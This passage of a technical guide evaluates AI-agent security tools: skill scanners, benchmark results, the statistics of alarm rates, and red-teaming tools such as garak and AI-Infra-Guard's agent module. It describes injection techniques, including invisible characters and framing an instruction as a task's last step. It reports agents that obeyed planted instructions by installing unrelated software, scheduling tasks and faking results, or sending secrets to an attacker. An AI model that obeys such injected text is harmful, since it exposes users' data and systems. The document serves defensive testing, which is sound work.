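SkillSpector and skill-scanner inspect packages that the operator points them to. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, can also find packages itself. According to Snyk's documentation from May 2026, it searches the computer for the configuration files of agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw, and lists the MCP servers and skills it finds there. This helps people who have tried several agents and no longer remember what they installed.

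Much of the scan runs on the operator's computer. For MCP servers that run as local programs, the configuration file contains the command that starts each server, and Agent Scan runs that command to get the server's tool descriptions. Scanning an untrusted configuration could therefore run an attacker's program. By default, the tool shows each command and waits for the operator to approve it. Snyk recommends using a container or virtual machine to scan configurations from strangers. The `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers` option skips the approval step for all servers.

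The tool runs some checks locally and others through Snyk's online service. The operator needs a Snyk account and an access token, and the tool sends Snyk the skills, agent applications, tool names and tool descriptions. Snyk says it doesn't store or log the contents or results of tool calls. Sharing this data is unlikely to matter for a public weather server, but a company's own skills may describe its internal systems and procedures in detail.

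Operators who don't want to send their skills can exclude them from the analysis with `--no-skills`. The `inspect` command prints the descriptions of tools, prompts and resources for the operator to read, without analysing them. It still has to start local servers to get them. For someone with only a few MCP servers, reading the output is a reasonable alternative to a full scan, though a person may overlook invisible characters or one bad sentence in the middle of a long description.

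Anyone who processes the results with scripts needs to know which version they have. According to a later copy of the documentation on TypingMind, version 0.6 replaced the earlier issue codes with a risk-based report and uses a newer analysis service, and Snyk plans to retire the 0.5 series.

### Checking agent code before deployment

Tools that operators write for their agents also need inspection, mostly for mistakes rather than malice. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a free scanner for this purpose. It mainly scans Python code, and the command `agent-audit scan ./project` checks a whole folder.

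The scanner's data-flow analysis marks values that an attacker might control, such as the inputs to a function, a web request or the output of a language model. It then follows them through the code to see whether they reach a dangerous operation, such as `eval()`, a system command or a database query. Each finding gets a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 for a function that the agent can call as a tool and 0.55 for any other function. Tools start higher because their inputs come from a model that may be following injected text. If the code appears to clean the input first, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20. It hides findings that score below 0.30.

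A tool function that appears to clean its input would therefore fall from 0.90 to 0.18 and disappear from the report, unless another adjustment raised it. That is sensible when the code uses `shlex.quote()`, which makes text safe to include in a shell command. But the scanner also counts `isinstance()` as cleaning, and that function only checks the input's type. A hostile command is text, so it can pass a check for text and then run.

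The scanner also checks credentials and permissions. It searches for exposed keys using more than 40 patterns, then measures how random the matched text looks to rule out placeholders such as `your-key-here`. It reads nine formats of MCP configuration file and reports servers that have overly broad access to files, require no login, run without a sandbox or come from an unverified source. It also looks for excessive privileges on the machine, such as a rule that lets a program act as administrator without a password.

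Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 code samples with 42 labelled flaws, some from published CVEs and others based on patterns in real agent projects. The scanner found 40 of the flaws and raised 6 false alarms.

| Kind of flaw | Number | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Injection and unwanted code execution | 19 | 19 |
| MCP configuration and components | 9 | 9 |
| Data and authentication | 14 | 12 |

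Both misses were in one sample written in TypeScript and Markdown. One was a password in a Markdown file, and the other was a background process with too many privileges, for which the scanner's rule wasn't working yet. Two free general-purpose code scanners also raised no false alarms. Semgrep found 10 of the flaws and Bandit found 11, but neither found any of the MCP flaws. Bandit found one flaw that the other two tools missed, so it is worth running as well.

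The test shows that the scanner's rules work on the kinds of flaw they were written for, and that general code scanners miss most of those flaws. It is much weaker evidence of how the scanner would perform on other people's projects, because the scanner's developers built the benchmark themselves and several of its 42 flaws correspond directly to rules they had written. Even with a random sample, finding 40 of 42 flaws would be compatible with a true recall of anywhere from about 84% to 99%.

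All six false alarms came from the checks on MCP configuration files, where there were only nine or ten real flaws to find, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses. More than a third of the warnings about MCP configuration were therefore wrong, even though overall precision was 87%. The samples also averaged nearly two flaws each. In an ordinary project with few real problems, false alarms could easily make up most of the report.

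The scanner's analysis follows data only within a single function, so it can miss a tool that passes its input to a helper function that runs it as a command. This pattern is common, and operators can look for it when a scan comes back clean. For JavaScript and TypeScript, the scanner does only a text search, which is a serious limit because many MCP servers use those languages.

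## How often skill scanners are right

Suppose an operator scans 100 skills, 10 of which are malicious. The scanner flags 12 skills, and 8 of those are malicious. Its recall is 80%, since it catches 8 of the 10 malicious skills, and its precision is 67%, since 8 of the 12 skills it flags are malicious. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless skills that it flags, is 4 out of 90, or about 4%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. This scanner's F1 is 0.73, and a perfect scanner's would be 1.

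Neither recall nor the false positive rate is very informative alone, because a scanner can get perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid false positives by flagging nothing. Precision also depends on how many of the scanned skills are harmless. If the operator added 900 harmless skills and the false positive rate stayed the same, the scanner would flag 40 of them. Only 8 of its 52 alarms would then be right, and its precision would fall from 67% to 15%.

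### A test of six detectors

The November study by Yang, Ying and colleagues is the most useful test so far because it compares the tools on the same skills and investigates their errors. It covers four scanners that public registries use, which are SkillSpector, Cisco's skill-scanner, AI-Infra-Guard and ClawHub's rule engine. It also covers two community tools, skillscan-security, which uses only rules, and skill-vetter, a skill whose review instructions the researchers had the coding agent Claude Code follow.

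The skills came from seven datasets. In five of them, the creators had planted the attacks, so the team kept the original labels. The other two contained skills found in public registries. The team removed duplicates, which cut one of these collections from 703 skills to 193, and reviewed the remaining 350 by hand. They judged separately whether each skill was meant to harm its user and whether it could do harm. They confirmed 243 as malicious, relabelled 53 as benign, and left out the other 54, which were either risky without bad intent or impossible to judge. The final test set had 886 malicious and 591 benign skills.

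The team tested the tools that need a language model with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. It ran the first two models on its own hardware. Each cell in the table gives the recall, then the false positive rate.

| Detector | Rules only | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's rule engine | 7.4% / 0% | – | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% / 50.4% | – | – | – |
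| skill-scanner | 36.1% / 12.0% | 95.1% / 17.8% | 94.1% / 17.6% | 88.1% / 16.6% |
| SkillSpector | 52.0% / 17.3% | 68.7% / 7.0% | 85.8% / 10.3% | 94.2% / 22.2% |
| skill-vetter | – | 93.0% / 6.3% | 92.4% / 7.1% | 94.6% / 30.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 87.5% / 13.6% | 79.8% / 7.3% | 86.1% / 8.5% |

The best combination was skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which missed 62 malicious skills and flagged 37 benign ones. ClawHub's engine flagged no benign skills but caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones. Of those 66, 61 came from one dataset of real skills, and the engine caught none in four of the seven datasets.

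The researchers left failed scans out of the percentages, and all 53 of skillscan-security's failed scans were of malicious skills. Counting those as misses lowers its recall to 80%.

Changing the model can matter as much as changing the scanner. With GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills but flagged nearly five times as many benign ones. Scanning each skill also cost about 51 cents, up from a tenth of a cent. Among the model-based scans, those that used more text or took longer were not more accurate.

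Operators should be cautious about the 93% because a scanner can change its verdict on the same skill from one run to the next. When the team repeated the scans three times with Qwen3.6, the overall scores barely moved, but on MalWild, one of the two collections of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts for 64% of the skills, SkillSpector for 57%, skill-vetter for 33% and skill-scanner for 16%. Anyone deciding about a single skill should therefore run a model-based scan more than once.

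The team also tested skill-vetter on SkillSafetyBench, a collection they had not used before. With Qwen3.6, the tool missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills on average, a recall of about 29%. With GPT-5.4, it missed about 52.

### Why they miss attacks and flag harmless skills

Rule-only scans mostly failed to recognise the attack. In 58% of their misses, no rule covered the malicious behaviour, and in another 25% the attack was written in plain English, as in `lost-bitcoin-10lil`.

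In 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the tool, scanners with a language model had identified the malicious content but still let the skill through. SkillSpector and skill-scanner often rated the content too low to trigger a block. In AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter, the model usually dismissed its own finding, often because the skill contained no executable code, even if its instructions sent the user to a harmful script elsewhere. AI-Infra-Guard also dismissed many findings as outside its scope. For example, it detected that a skill called `financial-analysis` told the agent to bias company valuations but classified this as a compliance matter.

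Operators should read the findings even when a skill passes. In one case, skill-vetter found that `project-init` downloaded and ran unverified code, and recommended removing that part or checking the code. But it didn't block the skill, so anyone who read only the verdict would have installed it unchanged.

Size limits caused some misses too. In 39 cases, skill-scanner's model never saw the skill's instructions because they were too long.

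To study false alarms, the researchers sorted 2,790 findings about benign skills by cause.

| What the scanner flagged | Share of findings | Typical harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local files | 36% | The skill logs in to its own service or reads its own settings |
| Code that an attacker might exploit | 19% | The input comes from the user's own machine, or the "code" is an example in the documentation |
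| A mismatch between description and behaviour | 12% | The author overstated a function or left out a permission |
| Text that resembles an injected instruction | 10% | "Do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" in a multi-step task |
| Installing software or running remote code | 9% | A well-known tool's official installation command |
| Content that the scanner couldn't fully inspect | 6% | A missing or inaccessible file |
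| Other causes | 7% | An unpinned dependency, or content that breaks the model's safety policy |

Some of these warnings point to real weaknesses. The study counts them as false alarms because it checks only whether a skill is malicious, but an operator who also wants to avoid careless code may find them useful.

Malicious and harmless skills do many of the same things, so stricter scanners would not solve the problem. For instance, skillscan-security reported undeclared network access in 48% of malicious skills and 29% of harmless ones.

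Better instructions to the model helped more. The researchers told skill-vetter not to dismiss an identified attack for the reasons above, and to require evidence of an attack before rejecting a skill. On 300 new skills from one of the original datasets, half of them malicious, this cut GPT-5.4's average number of false alarms from 66 to 9 and its misses from 11 to 6. But with Qwen3.6 on SkillSafetyBench, misses rose slightly.

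### Why Tencent's own scores are higher

Tencent reports better results for its own scanner, AI-Infra-Guard. In June, Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026), which develops the scanner, announced SkillTrustBench, a benchmark it built with a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. It has 5,520 cases selected from 62,652 skills. In their technical report, Yang and colleagues at Tencent ran the scanner on it with nine language models and got F1 scores from 0.957 to 0.985. The same scanner scored between 0.864 and 0.898 in the six-detector study.

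Since both teams used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it is possible to separate some of the causes.

| Test of AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cases that should be flagged | Harmless cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's leaderboard, June | 390 | 166 | 0.974 |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues, sample from SkillTrustBench | 150 | 150 | 0.933 |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues, all seven datasets | 886 | 591 | 0.864 |
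| Yang, Ying and colleagues, MalWild only | 95 | 34 | 0.159 |

A scanner's measured accuracy depends most on which skills it is tested on. MalWild is especially hard because its 34 benign skills look suspicious, and the original collectors had labelled them malicious. Synthetic attacks are usually easier to tell from harmless skills.

Scoring accounts for some of the difference between the first two rows. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* bases its scores on a subset of 556 cases: 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. Its "loose" F1 counts suspicious cases as ones the scanner should flag, whereas Yang, Ying and colleagues left them out. The leaderboard also has more than twice as many cases that should be flagged as normal ones, which raises precision. If the two groups were the same size and the error rates didn't change, the 0.974 would be about 0.966. The two teams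 also drew different samples and may have used different versions of the scanner.

The top score of 0.985 came from Claude Opus 4.6, which the independent study didn't test, so a stronger model may explain part of that gap. But the current leaderboard lists the same F1, precision, recall and false positive rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One of the two model names is probably wrong, so this ranking isn't a reliable basis for choosing a model.

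Tencent also improves its scanner by collecting errors and adjusting the prompts and rules, which could favour the kinds of case in its own benchmark. However, Yang, Ying and colleagues report that skill-vetter beats Tencent's scanner on recall and F1 in that benchmark.

A larger independent test gave results closer to theirs. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. AI-Infra-Guard, using GPT-5.4-mini, caught 86.6% of the malicious skills and flagged 15.5% of the popular ones. It caught 99% of the attacks in code but 75% of those in written instructions. Snyk Agent Scan flagged only 2% of the popular skills but missed 71% of the malicious ones. The researchers assumed that the popular skills were harmless because they had passed ClawHub's screening, so some of the apparent false alarms could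 be correct.

This test also shows that a scanner's detection rate can depend heavily on which malicious skills are in the dataset. VirusTotal caught 22% of all the malicious skills but 88% of the 703 that attackers had actually published. Most of those 703 delivered malware, usually through a fake program presented as a requirement, and two accounts had uploaded 81% of them. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware, so it would have looked like one of the best skill scanners in a test that used only these skills.

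### When scanners disagree

Different scanners rarely flag the same skills on ClawHub. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a rule-based scanner and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills as of 31 May. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

Much of this disagreement comes from SkillSpector, which flagged nearly half of all the skills, including 26,527 that neither of the other two scanners flagged. The other two also disagreed with each other. At least one of them flagged 9,073 skills, but both flagged the same skill in 586 cases, or about 6%.

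The researchers say the scanners' results differ because they check different things. VirusTotal checks bundled files for known malware, the rule-based scanner searches for risky patterns, and SkillSpector also examines what the instructions let the agent do. ClawHub's final verdicts are consistent with this explanation.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by SkillSpector |
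|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 6.8% |

These verdicts are automated, with GPT-5.5 producing 99.6% of them, so they can't show which scanner was right. The automated reviewer also receives the scanners' results before it decides, so VirusTotal's close match with the malicious verdicts may partly reflect the reviewer's reliance on VirusTotal's results.

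Koc and colleagues say the disagreement doesn't show a fault in the scanners. The scanners probably disagree partly because they cover different things, but the six-detector study also found plenty of plain errors. When scanners disagree, the operator can't just go by the majority and has to look at what each one found.

### What an alarm means when most skills are harmless

In the six-detector test, 96% of the alarms from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 were right, partly because 60% of the skills in the test were malicious. That is a far higher share than an operator would find in a registry.

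Suppose instead that only 0.3% of skills are malicious. That matches the share that ClawHub's automated review labelled malicious (206 of 67,453), but nobody has established the true figure. With 93.0% recall and a 6.3% false positive rate, a scan of 100,000 skills would give these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 279 | 21 | 300 |
| Harmless | 6,281 | 93,419 | 99,700 |
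| Total | 6,560 | 93,440 | 100,000 |

Only 279 of the 6,560 alarms, or about 4%, would be right. The scan would still be useful, because a skill that passes has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 333 for an unscanned skill. An alarm would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't be good evidence of an attack.

How often the same scanner is right depends heavily on the share of skills assumed to be malicious, and published counts of that share differ widely. Guo and colleagues cite a Snyk count of 76 malicious skills among 3,984 on ClawHub. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi, the security company that discovered the ClawHavoc campaign, which found 341 among 2,857.

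| Share of skills that are malicious | Basis | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Assumption based on ClawHub's automated verdicts | 4% |
| 1.9% | Snyk's count | 22% |
| 12% | Koi's audit of ClawHub | 67% |
| 60% | Six-detector test | 96% |

An operator's situation may fall anywhere in this range. A popular skill from a known developer is much less likely to be malicious than a new one from an unknown account, so the same warning is more likely to be correct for the new skill.

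Even ClawHub's rule engine could have this problem, although it raised no false alarms in the test. The test included only 591 benign skills, so it can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 0.5%. At that rate, the engine would wrongly flag about 500 of the 99,700 harmless skills and catch 22 of the 300 malicious ones, so again only about 4% of its alarms would be right.

Yang, Ying and colleagues collected SkillSpector's public reports for 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. If 0.3% of the skills are malicious, fewer than 1 in 150 of those warnings can be about a malicious skill, even if SkillSpector catches every one. Its false positive rate on the registry would be about 46%, at least twice its rate in any configuration of the six-detector test. The benign skills in that test may be easier to recognize as benign than typical ClawHub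 skills, or the registry may use a different version of SkillSpector or run it with a different model.

SkillSpector also reports excessive permissions and vulnerable dependencies, so many of these warnings may describe real risks in skills whose authors meant no harm. But "do not install" is poor advice if it applies to nearly half of available skills, because users who see it that often will probably learn to ignore it.

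### What running the skill adds

All these scanners assess a skill without running it. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), describes SkillVetBench, which adds a test run. Hossain and colleagues also use that name for a public leaderboard, where a language model assesses skills.

SkillVetBench contains 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills from ClawHub. A language model first reads each skill and decides whether it is suspicious. If VirusTotal or ClawHub's review has also flagged the skill, the researchers install it in a copy of OpenClaw inside a Docker container. They give the agent ordinary and hostile requests and record its commands, file changes and network connections. They change a skill's rating from suspicious to malicious only if they find harmful behaviour in the log and can trace it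 to the skill.

The reading stage flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones. The test runs gave stronger evidence about six of the 78, raising their rating to "malicious". The runs couldn't add new detections because the team ran only skills it had already flagged.

The best example is a skill called `update`, which claimed to check for new versions of other skills. When the team asked an agent using Claude Sonnet a routine question about versions, the agent tried to install an unrelated trading program and failed only because it lacked administrator rights. VirusTotal and OpenClaw's scanner had already marked the skill as suspicious, but the team could see from the log what it could lead an agent to do.

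Other logs are harder to interpret. After one hostile request, an agent using the skill `xiaohongshu_mcp` overwrote the skill's instructions, scheduled ten tasks to run every minute and saved invented results in its memory. The researchers had supplied the request, so this shows that an attacker could misuse the skill, not that its author was malicious. Most of the runs used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, and a current model might behave differently. Another skill's log recorded all ten tasks as successful even though the program the skill needed was missing.

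The perfect score at the reading stage also needs caution. In the team's tests, other language models acting as the judge rated between 35% and 95% of skills vulnerable. If those figures cover the same 100 skills, the model at 95% must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile with a report of no false alarms.

A test run that shows nothing unusual is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Guo and colleagues tested the malicious skills they had generated for their benchmark in a sandbox. Of 3,757 candidates, 543 never showed the intended behaviour, even after several attempts to fix them. The failure rate was 24% for attacks in written instructions, because their success depended on whether the agent obeyed. A skill that does nothing in a test might still cause harm later with a different model or request.

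## Testing a running agent by talking to it

Suppose a shop has an AI agent that answers customers' questions and can look up any order by its number. Even if the owner has closed all unneeded ports and the lookup tool's code has no flaws, the agent might show one customer another customer's order, because the model decides during the conversation which order to look up. It might also reveal a password from its instructions, use a tool in a way the owner never intended, or obey an instruction hidden in a complaint. Configuration files don't show how the model will respond, so the owner has to find these weaknesses by talking to the agent as an attacker would.

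### AI-Infra-Guard's agent test

AI-Infra-Guard has a module that uses one language model to attack an agent running on another. The operator connects it to an agent on a platform such as Dify or Coze, or to a web API. The module can then only send messages and read the replies. Yang and colleagues at Tencent describe three stages:

1. The attacking model talks to the agent to learn what it can do, such as read files, search documents or run code.
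2. Four workers attack in parallel, each with written instructions for one family of attacks. The instructions cover the ability that the attack needs, the messages to try, how to escalate after a refusal, and how to recognise success.
3. A review stage combines the results, sorts them by the categories of a standard list of agent risks from the security organisation OWASP, and attaches the exchange that supports each finding.

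Every message to a hosted agent costs money and counts towards its usage limits, so the module limits how many it sends. If the agent seems to lack the ability an attack needs, the worker sends at most one light probe. Otherwise it starts with direct requests and moves on to disguised ones, such as role play or encoded text, only after a refusal. It stops looking for a type of finding once it has confirmed one case, and it ends an attack that reaches the step limit without succeeding.

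These rules save money but can hide weaknesses. The module learns about the agent's tools from the agent's replies, so if the agent doesn't mention a file tool, the worker may barely test it. Operators know which tools they installed, so they can check that the module found them all. They should also repeat the test after fixing a finding, because the worker stopped at the first success and there may be other ways to get the same secret.

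### What counts as proof

Yang and colleagues rate the evidence for each family differently.

| Attack family | What the agent needs | Evidence of success | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking data | Nearly all agents qualify | A real key, personal record or system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Objective |
| Misusing tools | Tools for files, code or the network | A harmless command's output, a file's contents, or a marker from a test web page | Objective |
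| Obeying hidden instructions | Documents, search results or web pages as input | A marker that the planted text told the agent to write, or another change in behaviour | Semi-objective |
| Exceeding the caller's authority | User roles or several customers' data | Another person's data, or an action reserved for administrators | Subjective |

The markers are harmless strings like those in the MCP server tests. In the network test, the worker tries to get the agent to fetch a web page containing a marker, and reports a flaw only if the marker appears in the reply. If it does, the agent must have fetched the page, because it could hardly have guessed the string.

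Some of the other "objective" evidence is weaker. One test command prints a fixed word and the current username, so a model could make up plausible output without running it. A model may also invent a system prompt when asked for one. The operator can settle both cases by checking the agent's logs to see whether the command ran and comparing the leaked text with the real system prompt.

To test for hidden instructions, the worker pastes a fake document into its own chat message. In a real attack, the text would arrive in an email or a tool's output, and the agent might treat it differently there. A marker in the agent's reply doesn't always mean the agent failed, since a careful agent might quote the suspicious line to warn its user.

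Tests of authority are the hardest to judge from the conversation alone. If the shop's agent lists other people's orders, the orders could be real or invented. The owner can get better evidence by creating two dummy customers, storing a marker in one customer's order, and asking for that order as the other.

Yang and colleagues don't report how often the agent module's verdicts are right.

### Obeying in words and obeying in actions

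A larger experiment from August shows that the choice of proof can change the result a great deal. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) connected AI-Infra-Guard to DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents, and ran it with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In each run the agent had an ordinary task, such as summarising a web page, and the content it read contained a hidden instruction. The tools for sending email, running commands and transferring money were simulated and only recorded what the agent tried to do.

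The team combined 16 kinds of content, two formats (plain text and files) and 35 attack goals to make 1,120 cases. It delivered each case in 13 ways, for a total of 14,560 runs. An AI judge rated 5.3% of the attacks as fully successful.

That average combines two very different success rates. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to write something, with a marker as proof, and these succeeded 35.7% of the time. The other 32 required a tool action, such as sending an email to a particular address, and succeeded 2.5% of the time. The three writing goals account for more than half of all the successes. An agent that writes a marker does follow planted text, but it may be much less likely to take a harmful action than to write the marker.

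Success also depended on how the instruction was delivered. By the team's rule-based count, a plainly stated instruction in text succeeded 5.5% of the time, while presenting the same goals as the last step of a nearly finished task raised the rate to 16.6%. Instructions in invisible characters never succeeded in plain text but did in 25.5% of the runs that used files. Operators of agents that read files should therefore test them with files, because a test that pastes pretend documents into a chat message, like the one in AI-Infra-Guard's agent module, could miss this weakness.

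### Probe libraries

AI-Infra-Guard's agent module looks for one confirmed success of each type. garak, a free tool from NVIDIA, instead measures how often attacks succeed, using a library of more than 190 probes. It can test a model on an Ollama server or a complete application with a web API. A scan has four steps:

1. A probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, such as leaking the system prompt.
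2. The target responds to each prompt several times (five by default), because its answers vary.
3. A detector labels each response a hit, meaning the target failed, or a pass. Some detectors search for words, while others use a classifier or a language model.
4. An evaluator calculates the rates for each pair of probe and detector.

In an example from garak's *Reading the results*, a probe for profanity collected 20 responses from GPT-2, an old language model. One detector passed 17 of them, a pass rate of 85%.

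In March, 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security group, released a free scanner built on garak (*The AI security community needs better tools. Here's ours*). The scanner adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans, PDF reports and charts of the attack success rate over time, and it can test a chat page through the browser. It includes 179 probes from garak's library, according to 0DIN's documentation. 0DIN also has a proprietary library of probes based on flaws that researchers report for a reward, and says it will release some of these probes from time to time. For now, the free version mainly makes garak easier to run regularly.

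Many of the probes test for things like profanity or misinformation, which may not matter to someone whose agent sorts invoices. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a way to choose which behaviours to test for, but the feature was still experimental and incomplete in July.

### What a pass rate means

Two agents can have the same pass rate and very different weaknesses. Suppose each one responds five times to each of 10 attack prompts.

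| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that worked | All 10, once in five tries | 2 of the 10, every time |
| Responses that passed | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Prompts that worked at least once | 100% | 20% |

Anyone willing to repeat a question can get past agent A with any of the prompts. Agent B resists eight of them but always fails on the other two. For this reason, garak's *Reporting* warns that the overall attack success rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker, and adds a measure called hit@k. This estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts with the same prompt succeeds. If c of the n recorded responses to a prompt were hits, the formula is:

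hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For each of agent A's prompts, n is 5 and c is 1, so hit@1 is 20%, hit@3 is 60% and hit@5 is 100%. garak then averages the results across prompts.

Small samples add more uncertainty. An agent that fails 14% of attempts has about a one in 20 chance of passing 20 attempts in a row. garak can calculate a confidence interval when it has at least 30 results, but the interval accounts for a detector's mistakes only if garak has accuracy figures for that detector. Otherwise, the calculation treats the detector as perfect.

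Scores from different probes are not comparable, and garak's *FAQ* says the results have no scientific validity. garak also compares each target with a set of recent models, but garak's *Calibration* notes that a target can fail often and still do well in this comparison if the other models failed even more often. The most useful comparison is between two scans of the same agent, before and after a change, with the same probes and detectors. On 0DIN's charts, too, an update to the probes could move the line even if the agent stayed the same.

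### How often the judge is wrong

A pass rate is reliable only if the detector labels responses accurately. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared labels from garak 0.13.2's default detectors with those from the language model Grok-4.1, using about 23,000 responses from three models across 25 attack categories. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

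To estimate which judge was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in those 22 categories without seeing the other verdicts. The table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-5.2.

| Attack category | Default detectors | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to support false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Writing malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Direct prompt injection | 79.7% | 91.0% |
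| Instructions hidden in other text | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Reciting memorised text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

garak's default detectors did much better on hidden instructions, which matter most for agents, than on malware or false claims. The percentages measure agreement with another AI model, which is not quite the same as accuracy. On 200 responses that one of the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human 93% of the time. The study estimates that even with Grok-4.1 as the judge, reported success rates could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the category. garak has since reached version 0.18.0, so its current detectors may perform differently.

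As with skill scanners, false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. If 20 of 1,000 attacks worked and the judge labelled 89% of both successes and failures correctly, the scan would report a success rate of nearly 13% instead of 2%.

Better judging can add little to the cost of a scan. A full scan in the study cost about $15, and using Grok-4.1 to judge every category added $5.25. Using it only for the few categories with the most to gain added 15 cents and raised overall accuracy from 72% to about 82%. Operators can also read the responses themselves. garak saves all the hits in a separate log, which makes false alarms easy to find. To find missed attacks, the operator has to read some of the passes in the full report. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* gives the example of a detector that looks for a tag tied to a particular role-play attack and would miss a response that went along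 with the attack but left out the tag.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of prompts can't test how well an agent would resist someone who reads its refusals and tries something else. garak's prompts are also public, so developers may have trained their models to refuse those particular prompts.

garak has some probes that adapt, including one for agents with tools called Agent Breaker. According to garak's reference page, the probe uses a second language model to study each tool, plan an attack on it and learn from failed attempts. If the operator hasn't listed the agent's tools, the probe asks the agent about them. By default it makes up to five attempts per tool, each in a new conversation, and stops when one succeeds.

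Agent Breaker is off by default, so operators have to select it by name. Another model judges whether its attacks worked by reading the agent's replies, but an agent might claim to have deleted a file without doing so. Tencent's experiment had better evidence because the simulated tools recorded every call. Operators can get similar evidence by running Agent Breaker on a copy of the agent with dummy data and checking the tool logs. Five failed attempts per tool are still weak evidence that a patient attacker would fail.

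### Same settings, different model

Two studies from spring 2026 show how much variation a configuration audit can miss. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six language models, then repeated the tests with an extra layer that checks each tool call and asks a person to approve risky ones.

| Model | Attacks blocked, out of 47 | With the approval layer |
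|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (83%) | 43 |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68%) | 34 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 (49%) | 31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (28%) | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23%) | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17%) | 9 |

Without the approval layer, the study's average defence rate across all 47 scenarios and all models was about 45%. The 17% often associated with the study is the average for one category, sandbox escape, which has only three scenarios. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026), for example, gives 17% as the average for all 47 scenarios.

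The "sandbox" in those three scenarios was also just a working folder. The researchers tested whether the model would open files outside it, and their setup logged such attempts without blocking them. OpenClaw's Docker sandbox, if set up correctly, should block access to those files even if the model tries to open them.

In the other study, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five products based on it.

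| Product | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| QClaw (Tencent) | 54.9% |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu AI) | 49.5% |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot AI) | 40.8% |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | 29.6% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 19.4% |
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | 16.0% |

These successes vary in seriousness. Many of the test cases involve gathering information, such as a list of network connections, that an owner might want for ordinary reasons. About 26 of OpenClaw's 40 successes were of this kind, and none involved stealing credentials or sending data out. QClaw, by contrast, failed 86% of the credential tests and 80% of the tests that involved sending data out.

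The products also used different models, so the ranking doesn't show which platform is safest. OpenClaw and KimiClaw can be compared more fairly because the researchers tested both with the same model, Kimi K2.5. Attempts to move from one machine to others on the network succeeded 8% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on KimiClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the platforms, including how they connect tools and how readily they continue through several steps.

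The results from Shan and colleagues matter more to someone relying on OpenClaw's built-in security audit. The number of blocked attacks ranged from 8 to 39 across six installations that differed only in their model. The audit would give nearly the same findings for all six, differing at most in its check for small models.

In one scenario, the researchers asked the agent to summarise a file containing a hidden instruction to send the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to an attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused, but Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 carried out the instruction, even with the approval layer on.

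Neither team started from an installation that had passed an audit, and a strict list of permitted commands would have stopped some of the attacks. The models date from early 2026 or before, so their individual rates are a poor guide to current ones. But the models differed widely, so operators should repeat their conversation tests whenever they switch models or the provider updates the one they use, even if the configuration audit still finds no problems.

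## Risks that the audit tools themselves bring

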